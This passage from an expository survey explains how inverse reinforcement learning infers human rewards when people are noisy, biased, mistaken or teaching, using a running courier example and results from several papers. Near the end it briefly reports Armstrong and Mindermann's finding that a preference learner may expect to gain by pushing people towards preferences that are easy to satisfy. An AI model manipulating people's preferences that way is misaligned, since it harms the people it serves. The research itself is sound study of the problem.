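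A low β̂ can lead to the wrong reward even when the person is perfect. Ghosal and colleagues claim that it does little harm in this case, because the true reward maximises the likelihood whatever β̂ is, but their proof ignores the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which also depends on the reward. Suppose an optimal courier with w = 0.6 always takes A. With β̂ = 1, the model gives each trip a probability of 0.86 if w is 0.6 and 0.99 if w is 1, so the maximum likelihood estimate is w = 1. A weaker claim is true and is enough to explain the asymmetry. When the person chooses the best of three options, that choice has a probability of at least a third under the true reward for any β̂, whereas the probability of a mistake approaches zero as β̂ grows.

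*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar result with a newer Bayesian method, tested on simulated demonstrators that ranged from random to optimal. With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed the demonstrator was less reliable than was actually the case. With more demonstrations this advantage shrank, though slightly underestimating reliability still seemed safer than overestimating it.

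#### Which question to ask

A learner that can choose what to ask also uses beta to predict which answers will be informative. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations revealed more than comparisons only when the person was reliable. A demonstrator picks from every possible trajectory, which gives a reliable person more ways to show what they want, but a very noisy person will often pick something uninformative. A comparison can instead offer two options that are both relevant to the question.

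Setting beta too low also causes problems. In one test, the simulated person was poor at demonstrating (beta of 0.1) and excellent at comparing (beta of 10). A learner that assumed a beta of 1 for both gave the comparisons too little weight. Using the correct betas mattered greatly in this test for deciding what to ask the person.

Seven people took part in a user study on the same kind of grid. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, with slippery controls that made demonstrating difficult. The study fitted beta on four of the rewards and used it to infer the fifth. The fitted beta helped with demonstrations, made no difference to comparisons (which people got nearly right anyway), and helped most when the learner could choose between the two. A study of seven people on a grid is weak evidence about robots or drivers in general. It also isn't clear how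 to give somebody a calibration reward outside a laboratory, since a courier told to act as if each minute were worth 1.50 euros may go on driving as she always does.

#### One person, several betas

A single value of beta for each type of feedback may still be too coarse. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) makes beta a function of the state, so the courier could be reliable on the motorway and erratic in the old town. Its results are preliminary. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives a person a separate rationality coefficient for each feature, because someone who is paying attention to travel time may overlook tolls. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies beta between individual comparisons of a language model's answers, which in effect gives less weight to comparisons that bias has probably affected.

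Reliability can also change with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models someone who is still learning what she likes. She makes Boltzmann choices based on her current estimate of the reward, which converges to the true reward. An observer using this model should trust the courier's later trips more than her first ones.

### Mistakes without noise

Suppose a courier with w = 0.2 wrongly believes that A and B each charge 8 euros. She therefore values A at −8.4, B at −9.4 and C at −5.8, and she always takes C, with no noise in her behaviour. If she knew the correct tolls, she would take B.

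An observer who doesn't know about the courier's belief sees her take C on every one of many trips. With beta at 1, the best-fitting w is zero, which would mean that she doesn't value her time. Even then, the model predicts B about as often as C, because the two routes are equally good if time doesn't matter. If the observer somehow knows that w is 0.2 and fits beta instead, the best fit is beta = 0, which would mean that she picks routes at random, even though she always takes the same one.

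The alternative is to include the demonstrator's beliefs in the model. With beta kept at 1, the observer starts with a 99 per cent probability that a money-saver knows the true tolls and a 1 per cent probability that she believes the false ones. She would choose C with probability 0.10 if she knows the tolls and 0.91 if she has them wrong, so each trip on C favours the false belief by about 9.3 to 1. After three such trips, the false belief has a probability of 89 per cent. The observer can then predict that she would switch to B if someone corrected her, which it could not have done by changing beta alone.

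This works because the observer thought of the false belief beforehand and had a precise version of it to test.

### Temptation and ignorance

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models both false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. It gives the example of a man who smokes every day and wishes he didn't. A model could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

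In their model, an agent at delay d from the present values an action by

EU(s, a, d) = U(s,a) / (1 + kd) + E[ EU(s′, a′, d + 1) ],

where U is the agent's utility (its reward), k sets how steeply it discounts, and the expectation runs over the next state s′ and the next action a′. It picks its actual action with probability proportional to exp(α EU(s, a, 0)), so α does the work of beta.

The naïve and sophisticated planners in the gym example differ here only in how they predict a′. The naïve planner evaluates a′ at delay d + 1, while the sophisticated planner evaluates it at delay 0, because tomorrow will feel like the present by then. If the agent is unsure which state it is in, such as whether a shop is open, it assigns each possibility a probability, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes more, and uses them to average its values over the possibilities.

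#### Donuts and vegetables

Alice is walking to lunch on a small grid. She takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way, having already passed up a nearer branch of the same chain. Her walk makes no sense as a plan to reach either the donuts or the cafe. It makes sense if she is a naïve planner who wanted vegetables until she got close enough to the donuts.

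In a simplified version, the cafe is worth c, the donuts are worth d, k is 1, and the only donut shop is 4 steps away and the cafe 6. At the start she prefers the cafe if c/7 is more than d/5. Three steps later, the shop is 1 step away and the cafe 3, and she gives in if d/2 is more than c/4. Both conditions hold only if c is between 1.4 and 2 times d. So one lunch that ended in donuts implies that she values the cafe more, but not enough to walk past the shop.

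Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated. She foresees what would happen at the donut shop and takes a longer route to the cafe.

Evans and colleagues define an agent by its initial beliefs, utilities, type (no discounting, naïve or sophisticated), k and α. To infer these parameters from such walks, they put a uniform prior on each, divide the continuous ones into a grid, and compute the joint posterior exactly.

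A joint posterior matters because the explanations depend on each other. Beth's detour also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. The walk suggests that she wanted noodles if she believed the shop was open, but gives no information about how she feels about noodles if she knew it was closed. A posterior over utilities alone would not distinguish these two cases.

In the most striking case, the agent ends up with donuts for two of three lunches and at the cafe for the other, after Beth's detour. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, and a higher one if the prior makes very noisy agents less likely. That is barely better than even, but an observer who only counted choices would have been fairly sure that the agent preferred donuts.

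#### What human judges thought

There is no true answer for an invented diner, so Evans and colleagues compared the model with people's judgements. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's walk, along with earlier lunches that showed a liking for the cafe. They rated four explanations, and rated most highly that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

In the second experiment, people had no such history and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. They often suggested that Alice didn't know about the nearer donut shop, or that Beth had been hoping for noodles. The model's three most likely explanations were the same as people's in each case, and both rankings put false beliefs and plain preferences ahead of temptation. Temptation explains the walks only if the utilities fall in a narrow range, as they did for c and d above.

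In the third, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54 per cent judged that the agent preferred the cafe. The reported margin of error is 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split, but it counts against the idea that people simply assume the most frequent choice is the favourite.

Agreement with human judges shows that the model's inferences are natural, but people often misread each other's motives, and Evans and colleagues themselves wanted a better standard. The approach also needs someone to specify each bias in advance. Later work has covered more biases. For example, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses people's behaviour to infer biases in what they notice.

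### When a bias helps the observer

How much does it matter to get the bias right? Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this on simulated people, since nobody can look up a real person's true reward or choose their biases for them. They started from the Bellman update, the step that a planner repeats to work out the value of each state:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ p(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ].

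Each bias changes one part of it.

| Bias | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Random error | A Boltzmann-weighted average replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | Each probability is raised to a power n, then rescaled |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes gain probability, or bad ones do |
| Loss aversion (prospect bias) | Rewards shrink towards their logarithm, with losses weighted by c |
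| Caring about peaks (extremal) | A maximum takes the place of the sum of present and future |
| Myopia | γ is lower, or planning stops after h steps |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The sum is divided by 1 + kV(s′) |

An optimist multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × its value) and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the drawbridge example, the bridge is up half the time, which has a value of −6. With ω = 0.5, an optimist acts as if the bridge were down 95 per cent of the time, so she always prefers the bridge to a safe road worth −3.

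The main test used 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. Chan and colleagues computed exact posteriors from trajectories of up to 30 steps and scored them by log loss, the negative log of the probability assigned to the true reward, so lower scores are better.

When the observer modelled the bias correctly, a biased person could reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one. This was true for at least one setting of every type of bias except loss aversion. With the longest trajectories, a moderate optimist was the most informative. Results were similar on a five-by-five grid with holes in the ice.

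The reason is that rational behaviour is often the same for many rewards. On the icy grid, a rational walker goes round a hole to the larger of two prizes, whether the nearer, smaller prize is worth 1 or nothing. A myopic walker, who plans only five steps ahead, goes for the near prize only when it is worth something. The observer can therefore learn about the near prize's value only from the myopic walker.

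A driving simulation produced the same effect. The driver had to merge into traffic and had one of four possible rewards, so an observer who learned nothing would have a log loss of 1.386. Watching drivers who planned three steps ahead reduced the loss to 0.690, while watching those who planned seven steps ahead reduced it only to 1.383. The far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way whatever their reward, but the short-sighted drivers who cared most about speed left the road to overtake.

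Chan and colleagues also prove that the gap can be as large as possible. In some environments, an observer can learn nothing about the reward from a rational person's complete policy, but can identify it exactly from a Boltzmann-rational person's. The result assumes complete policies, so it describes the limit of unlimited data, not what one would learn from a few trips. It also holds only if the observer has the right model of the person.

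### When the wrong model is worse than none

Chan and colleagues then had the observer assume the standard noise model, with beta set to 10, while the people remained biased. The inferences got so much worse that an observer could do better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. The loss from using the wrong model was far larger than any difference between biases.

Looking at evidence can be worse than not looking. Suppose the courier who wrongly believes that roadworks have stretched route A to 20 minutes is a time-saver. She would take B whatever her w, so an observer who starts at even odds ought to stay there. But under the noise model with beta = 1, each trip on B favours the hypothesis that she is a money-saver by 5.1 to 1. After four trips the observer favours the wrong hypothesis by 678 to 1, and the log loss has risen from 0.69 to 6.5.

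With beta at 0.1, the same four trips favour the wrong courier by only 1.09 to 1, so a low beta limits the damage when the model is wrong. This helps to reconcile Chan and colleagues' result with the finding by Ghosal and colleagues, who fitted beta, that noise models can cope with some biases. In Ghosal and colleagues' tests on biased people, fitting beta improved on the default of 1 for myopia and for caring about peaks, but not for optimism. It often did much worse than using the true model of the bias.

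They found two reasons for this. The best-fitting beta for an optimist changed from one reward to another, so a value fitted on calibration rewards didn't carry over. For extreme myopia it did carry over, and the noise model fitted the behaviour closely, but the fit was about equally good under every reward, so a close fit to behaviour doesn't guarantee that the reward will be inferred correctly.

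A rough model of the bias may be enough. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who treated mistakes as noise. It even helped to assume the wrong form of myopia, such as a low discount factor when people actually stopped planning after a few steps, or the reverse. But each person in these tests had only one bias, and the observer knew which type to look for, whereas real demonstrators have several biases at once. Theorems are needed to establish how much damage a slightly wrong model can do, and whether an observer could learn the biases from behaviour is a further question.

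### Modelling the habit instead of the cause

An observer can often see that a person keeps making the same mistake but not know why. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) offers a model for this case. In its example, someone walks to work by one of three routes. B is the shortest, but she takes A for four days. Most people would predict A on the fifth day. Boltzmann rationality still predicts B if the observer already knows that she wants a short walk, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the others.

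Their remedy is to apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π. A person draws a policy once and then sticks to it. The observer starts from this distribution, updates it by Bayes' rule after each action, and predicts the next action by averaging over the policies that remain plausible.

A rough version with the courier has only three policies (always A, always B and always C), weighted by the reward per trip, with beta at 1. A money-saver has a 10 per cent chance of being an always-C courier, so the probability of ten trips in a row on C is also 10 per cent. If the courier chose independently on each trip, it would be about one in 12 billion.

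This changes what the trips imply about w. Ten trips on C now favour the money-saver by 279 to 1, exactly as one trip does, because a habit counts as a single choice. But four trips on A favour the time-saver by only 4.8 to 1 instead of 534. An observer who allows for habits has to accept that repetition adds little, and needs to see the person in different situations to learn more. (Real policies can mix routes, so the true version of the model is less extreme.)

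Larger problems have too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the state and a random vector as input, and each value of the vector gives a different policy. The network is trained to produce policies that have high returns and differ from one another. A second network learns from thousands of simulated episodes to predict the next action from everything the person has done so far.

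#### Predicting cooks

The test used recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup, on three kitchen layouts. Neither Boltzmann rationality nor a policy trained to play optimally with a copy of itself predicted the players' next actions better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, but without cloning's training data, which was recordings of other people in the same kitchens. It used only the reward and the current player's behaviour so far, in episodes of less than three minutes. When a player kept making the same poor move in a state that came up repeatedly, the policy distribution learned to predict that move.

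Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners on each model and paired them with a simulated player cloned from human recordings. Partners trained on the policy distribution did better than those trained on Boltzmann rationality in all three kitchens. Surprisingly, it made little difference whether the partners could remember the player's earlier actions. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect this is because partners with memory are hard to train.

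The reward was known throughout, since everyone in Overcooked wants to deliver soup. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model which can't explain behaviour under a known reward is unlikely to recover an unknown one, and they expect theirs to do better. That is plausible, but they left the test to future work, and predicting behaviour better doesn't guarantee inferring the reward better. After a week of trips on C by the courier who is wrong about the tolls, the policy distribution would correctly predict another. But it would still predict C after someone told her the real prices, even though she would then take B.

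## How far wrong can the inference go if the demonstrator is modelled wrongly?

In Chan and colleagues' simulations, using a wrong model of the demonstrator was sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour. Nobody has an exactly right model of a person, so the practical question is whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

In the courier example, a small error in the observer's model of the courier causes a small error in the inferred reward. Suppose she is a time-saver (w = 0.6) who makes Boltzmann choices with beta = 1, but believes that route A takes 11 minutes when it really takes 10. An observer who assumes that she knows the true time will settle on w = 0.53 after many trips. The error is much larger with the earlier false belief about roadworks, which made A seem to take 20 minutes and would lead the observer to settle on w = 0.18.

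Two groups of researchers have asked whether this holds in general, and their answers look like opposites.

### What a robust model would guarantee

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start by defining robustness. Write f(r) for the behaviour that the observer expects from someone with reward r, and g(r) for the behaviour that r really produces. With unlimited data, the observer ends up with some reward whose expected behaviour matches what the demonstrator did. The model f is robust to g if

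f(r₁) = g(r₂) implies that r₁ and r₂ are equivalent.

Here r₂ is the true reward and r₁ is the inferred one. The definition also requires that f gives an equivalent reward when f is correct, and that g never produces behaviour that f rules out. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

The optimality model isn't robust to any misspecification, even in the weaker sense. Suppose the observer expects the demonstrator to take every optimal action some of the time and never take any other. Each set of optimal actions then corresponds to exactly one group of equivalent rewards. If the demonstrator uses a set of actions other than the optimal ones for her reward, her behaviour fits either no reward or a reward from the wrong group.

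An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about much more and still find the best action, because the observer infers it from which action is most frequent. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies whenever the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often. Suppose the time-saver drives her best route except on one day in twenty, when she picks at random. She then takes A on 96.7 per cent of trips and B and C on 1.7 per cent each. A Boltzmann observer who can choose any reward will correctly infer that A is best, but will wrongly infer that B and C are equally good, although she values B 6 units more than C. The observer gets the whole ranking right if only beta is wrong, because that just rescales the reward, but not if anything else is wrong. Similarly, an observer who assumes maximum causal entropy recovers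 the whole ranking if the entropy weight is wrong, but not if anything else is.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, because potential shaping and the other reward changes that cannot be detected from behaviour are harmless only for one discount factor and one set of transition probabilities. If the payment and the charge at the roundabout are both multiplied by a hundred, a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.90 is enough to leave a profit of 10.

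### How a slight error can reverse the answer

The 2023 definition counts any difference in optimal policies, however trivial, as a failure. Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that a nearly correct discount factor would give a similar reward, but left the question open. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between rewards, called STARC, and found that in the worst case the reward may not be similar even when the discount factor is nearly correct.

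To compute the distance:

1. For each reward, consider all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping or by moving reward between the outcomes of an action. Keep the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Rescale it to length 1.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It also bounds, up to a constant, the share of the available return that a planner could lose by optimising one reward in place of the other. For the courier's three routes, the first step just subtracts the average reward from each. The money-saver and the time-saver are 0.47 apart.

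The theorem is that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount at all, no model that ignores potential shaping can guarantee a distance below 0.5, in any environment where actions make a difference. The same is true of wrong transition probabilities and models that ignore moves of reward between outcomes. So the observer cannot rule out an error larger than mistaking one courier for the other. (Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. By their formula orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart, but 0.5 is still a large error.)

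Their example for transition probabilities is a walker on a tiled floor who can step up, down, left or right. When the floor is wet, a step to the right goes straight, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability, and the other steps slip in the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. On the wet floor, a step to the right averages 1 under both rewards, so both produce the same behaviour. On a dry floor there are no diagonal moves, so the walker goes right under the first reward and left under the second. An observer who watches her on the wet floor and thinks it is dry will infer that she likes going right, which is the opposite of the truth if she has the second reward.

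The problem remains even if the floor is less slippery. If each diagonal has a probability of only 1 per cent, a reward of 99 for the right-hand diagonals has the same effect as the reward of 2 did before. But the required reward becomes less plausible as the modelling error shrinks, because few people value an accidental diagonal slip 99 times as much as they dislike a straight step.

Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed policy. If we shrink the money-saver's reward a hundredfold, she takes routes A, B and C on 33.2, 33.7 and 33.0 per cent of trips. Someone with the opposite reward takes them on 33.4, 33.0 and 33.6 per cent. An error of less than one percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred ranking. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve this, because a reward can contain large terms that cancel out and still leave the person almost indifferent between routes.

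### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with a negative result. They infer the reward's parameters θ by maximum likelihood. For any set of recorded continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator who is as close as one likes to the assumed model, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one.

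The construction adds narrow spikes to the probability density of the demonstrator's actions. Suppose the log shows that the courier drove at exactly 51.37 km/h, and the true reward is far from the one that the observer would infer. Suppose also that people with this true reward, and only they, are unusually likely to drive at speeds extremely close to 51.37 km/h. If the spike is narrow enough, it contains almost no probability, so the demonstrator differs very little from the assumed model. But the recorded speed is on the spike, so an observer who knew about the spike would infer the true reward. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, since the demonstrator's deviations from the model have to coincide with the recorded actions. A new set of recordings would almost certainly miss the spikes.

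Their positive result needs two assumptions. One reward must fit the data best, and the logarithm of each action's probability must be *strongly concave* in θ, which means that it curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some positive number c. Then

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(π* ‖ π̃) ],

where θ̃ is the inferred reward, θ* is the true one, π* is how the demonstrator acts and π̃ is how the observer thinks she acts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the assumed probabilities predict her actions. The average on the right covers the states she visits, under her true reward only. For the courier with beta = 1, c is about 0.43. If she overestimates route A by a minute, the bound allows an error of up to 0.37 in w, and the actual error is 0.07.

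Hong and colleagues then show that the divergence itself grows at most linearly with the size of a false belief about the environment, or with the error in the discount factor. These bounds are very loose. With the settings of their gridworld (five actions, a discount factor of 0.98 and a top reward of 3), the multiplier on the error is 75,000.

The experiments are therefore better evidence than these bounds. In three gridworlds, simulated people chose between a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping point worth 1, with lava on the way and a 30 per cent chance of moving in the wrong direction. Some underestimated that chance and others were short-sighted. In the game Lunar Lander, the unknown reward was the position of the landing pad, and the simulated pilots either misjudged their engines or had not finished learning to fly. In every case, small divergences came with small errors in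 the inferred reward.

Ten people also played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate their recorded play and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the observer a series of models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one, and the reward error fell as the share of the human policy rose. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the models moved in a straight line to the policy that produced the behaviour, and improvements to models of people won't usually do that.

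### Do the two results conflict?

Hong and colleagues' assumptions exclude the cases that Skalse and Abate use. If two rewards produce identical behaviour, the likelihood is flat along the line between them, so the constant c is zero and the bound is infinite. The roundabout payments and the walker's diagonals are both flat directions of this kind. In each of their experiments, Hong and colleagues inferred only a single number, so such directions could not arise.

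The two papers also measure error differently. For the nearly indifferent courier, a reversed reward is a tiny error in Hong and colleagues' squared distance, because all the numbers involved are small, but it is the largest possible error in the STARC distance. A planner that used the reversed reward would lose the full difference in reward between the best and worst plans, though that difference is small in absolute terms.

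Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have more than one best-fitting reward, and that Hong and colleagues never establish when strong concavity holds. The second point is fair, since Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid where strong concavity fails. In that grid, moving up is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. But Skalse and Abate's theorems concern the worst reward that fits, so they rule out a general guarantee without showing that large errors are common. Skalse and Abate also accept that restricting the possible rewards may remove their counterexamples.

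How far wrong the inference can go therefore depends heavily on how freely the observer lets the reward vary. Fitting a few weights on known features is closer to Hong and colleagues' setting, while fitting a neural network to every transition is closer to Skalse and Abate's. But restricting the reward can rule out the true one. If the courier chooses C for the view of the river, no value of w is right, however well the observer models her mistakes.

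### Options the person didn't have

An observer can also model a person's decision-making correctly and still be wrong about which options she noticed. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts because she didn't notice a cheaper and larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

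The denominator of the Boltzmann formula sums over the options the person could have chosen, so an observer that is wrong about those options can misjudge the evidence. Suppose route B is closed to the courier's van and the observer doesn't know. A money-saver who picks the best open route takes A. Four trips on A favour the time-saver by 534 to 1 if the observer thinks B was available, but by only 5.7 to 1 if it knows B was closed.

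Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by how the robot's assumed list of options overlaps with the person's real one, and by whether the person had access to the best option on either list. They leave out cases where the person chooses something that isn't on the robot's list, because the robot can then detect the error. In simulations on four gridworlds, they gave the person and the robot different random lists. Median regret, the return lost because of the wrong list, was zero for every type of error. When the person had access to the best option, a robot whose list was too short tended to become overconfident, and one whose list was too long tended to become underconfident.

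Some errors cancel out on average. Suppose the person would choose the same option from the real list as from the one the robot assumes. Swapping the two lists then also swaps the robot's belief with the belief it should have, which turns any loss into an equal gain. If both arrangements are equally likely, the expected loss is zero. A particular error can still cause a loss, though, and modellers may well be more likely to overlook a person's limits than to invent them.

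The worst errors occurred when each list contained an option missing from the other and the best option was only on the robot's list. Regret could then be ten times the maximum for related types of error. Suppose A and B are both closed and the courier's real choice is between C and a ferry that takes an hour. A time-saver sensibly takes C. An observer whose list is A, B and C sees her pick the worst of the three for a time-saver, and this one trip favours the money-saver by 279 to 1. If the ferry had been on its list, the observer would at least have seen that she rejected something worse.

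A more realistic test used a person who considered only paths that ended at the goal, because the word "goal" suggested to her that she had to finish there. The robot assumed that she had also considered a path that avoided lava but never reached the goal. She took a long path through some lava, and the robot's resulting policy lost 0.67 of return, compared with the 2 that reaching the goal was worth.

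### Information missing from the record

Sometimes the demonstrator knew something that the data omit. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who correctly give one treatment to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and another to everyone else. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, ordinary IRL will conclude that the second treatment is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

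A column missing from the doctors' records is harder to handle than a gap in a recording, because nothing in the records shows that it is absent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) deals with gaps such as a lost GPS signal, where the observer knows which part of the trip is missing and can calculate the likelihood of the rest.

Benac and colleagues don't try to recover the missing information. They assume that the doctors are near-optimal and ask how much would have to be missing for this to be true. Each patient n gets a personal adjustment to a shared reward:

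rₙ(x,a) = r(x,a) + Σₖ κₖ(x) · zₙ(k,a),

where x is the recorded state. Each κₖ is a bell-shaped bump centred on one region of the recorded data, and zₙ(k,a) says how much to raise or lower the reward of treatment a there. The size of the adjustment is the sum of the absolute values of zₙ. The bumps have a fixed height because otherwise one could make zₙ as small as one liked by making the bumps taller.

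The algorithm first sets every zₙ to zero and fits the shared reward by a form of maximum causal entropy IRL, to explain as many of the doctors' choices as possible from the recorded data. It then freezes that reward and looks for the smallest adjustments that account for the remaining choices. It keeps them small because a large enough zₙ could encode a doctor's entire sequence of actions.

The blood pressure example can be worked out for a single decision. Benac and colleagues set the randomness of choice to 0.3, which corresponds to a beta of 3.3. The first phase finds that the second treatment is better by 0.3 × log 3, or 0.33. To make each doctor's actual choice 95 per cent likely, the second phase needs an adjustment of about 1.21 for a patient with low blood pressure and 0.55 for anyone else. These adjustments separate the two groups, although the algorithm receives no blood pressure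 readings.

Benac and colleagues tested the method on synthetic navigation tasks, a simulator of cancer treatment and records from intensive care. They report that the adjustments grew in proportion to the amount of missing information, changed little when the missing feature was unimportant, and separated trajectories by their hidden context. A hospital that found large adjustments might collect better data before using its records to evaluate treatments. But the adjustments in the example would be the same if a quarter of the doctors had been careless, so they measure missing information only if one assumes that the doctors were careful.

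### Demonstrations meant to teach

People also behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. A *literal* demonstrator just does the task, while a *pedagogic* one chooses actions that will reveal what she wants. A money-saver who is training a colleague might take route C instead of her usual route B, because C is much stronger evidence of thrift.

An observer that mistakes this lesson for ordinary driving still learns that she cares more about money, but it will exaggerate that preference by setting w to zero, as it did with the courier who was wrong about the tolls.

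The opposite mistake can be much worse. Suppose the observer thinks that the courier is teaching. It expects a time-saver to take A and a money-saver to take C, except on one day in twenty, when she picks at random. A trip on A is then 58-to-1 evidence for a time-saver, a trip on C is equally strong evidence for a money-saver, and a trip on B is no evidence either way. But a money-saver who is only doing her job, with beta = 1, takes A on 18 per cent of trips and C on 10 per cent. Because she takes A more often than C, the observer becomes more certain that she is a time-saver the longer it watches.

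Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) that a literal reading is the safer assumption when the person and the learner want the same outcome. Write U(demonstrator, observer) for how well things turn out. The literal observer responds as well as possible to a literal demonstrator, the teacher chooses the best demonstrations for a literal observer, and the pedagogic observer responds as well as possible to the teacher. Each of these definitions supplies one inequality:

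U(teacher, pedagogic) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

If the observer reads a teacher literally, as though she were an ordinary demonstrator, some of her effort is wasted, but the outcome is at least as good as with an ordinary demonstrator. This is the middle inequality, and it assumes that the teacher correctly predicts how the observer will interpret her. Reading an ordinary demonstrator as a teacher gives the worst outcome of the four combinations. Milli and Dragan's experiments with human data also favoured the literal reading. In the courier example, a colleague who copies her route and ignores the reason for it will be ten minutes late every day.

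## Can mistakes be told apart from preferences by observation alone?

A courier takes route C every day. Route B has the same toll and is ten minutes quicker, so either she keeps making a mistake or she values something about C that the observer has left out. An old satnav may be sending her that way, or she may like the view of the river. For a money-saver with w = 0.2, C is worth 2 units of reward less than B, so a view worth more than 2 units a trip would make C the best route. Evans and colleagues could compare explanations like these because they had specified the possible biases in advance. Could an observer who hasn't done so find the answer by watching her for long enough?

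Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation alone cannot distinguish mistakes from preferences. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward R is what she wants, and the *planner* p is the function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, false beliefs and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

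Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π completely, including what the demonstrator would do in situations that have never come up. This keeps the problem separate from a shortage of data. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with π if p(R) = π. The observer must pick the right pair from all the compatible ones.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One example is the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives.

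So the courier's trips don't rule out any reward. She may want to save money, waste money or crash the van, as long as her planner always sends her down C.

If the observer knows how the demonstrator plans, seeing her in a second environment often resolves the remaining ambiguity. It can't help here, because π already includes what she would do in every environment. Suppose someone gives her a new satnav and she switches to B. She may have been lost before, or she may be a flawless planner who enjoys obeying satnavs. Her own explanation doesn't settle the matter either, because it is also behaviour, and to use it the observer must assume that she knows her reasons and reports them honestly.

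Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of the policy under a reward is

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R,p) P(p),

where the sum runs over planners. It has no value until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner, and the behaviour doesn't supply it.

#### How much a learner could lose

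Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues on regret, which is how much less return a policy earns than the best policy. For any policy a learner follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, observing the person cannot rule out that reward.

Suppose each of the three routes can be worth anything from −1 to 1. A learner that always takes A could then have a regret of 2, the largest possible. A learner that picks each route with equal probability could have an expected regret of 4/3, because one route might be worth 1 and the others −1. No other way of choosing has a better worst case. With only two routes, a coin toss would reduce the worst case to 1, half the maximum.

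This describes the worst reward, not a typical one. Mistaking behaviour for preference can also give a learner a bad incentive. If a manipulative advertisement makes people buy a product, an observer who treats every purchase as rational will conclude that the buyers like it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learner that gives even a little credence to such an interpretation may expect to gain by pushing people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy.

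### Why simple explanations don't help

A planner that sends the courier down C whatever she wants sounds like a cheat. Machine learning has other "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method works without assumptions, and a general preference for simple hypotheses is usually enough to avoid them. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that it isn't enough here. They give three compatible pairs that are very simple and clearly wrong:

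| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and takes C anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never errs |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always does it |

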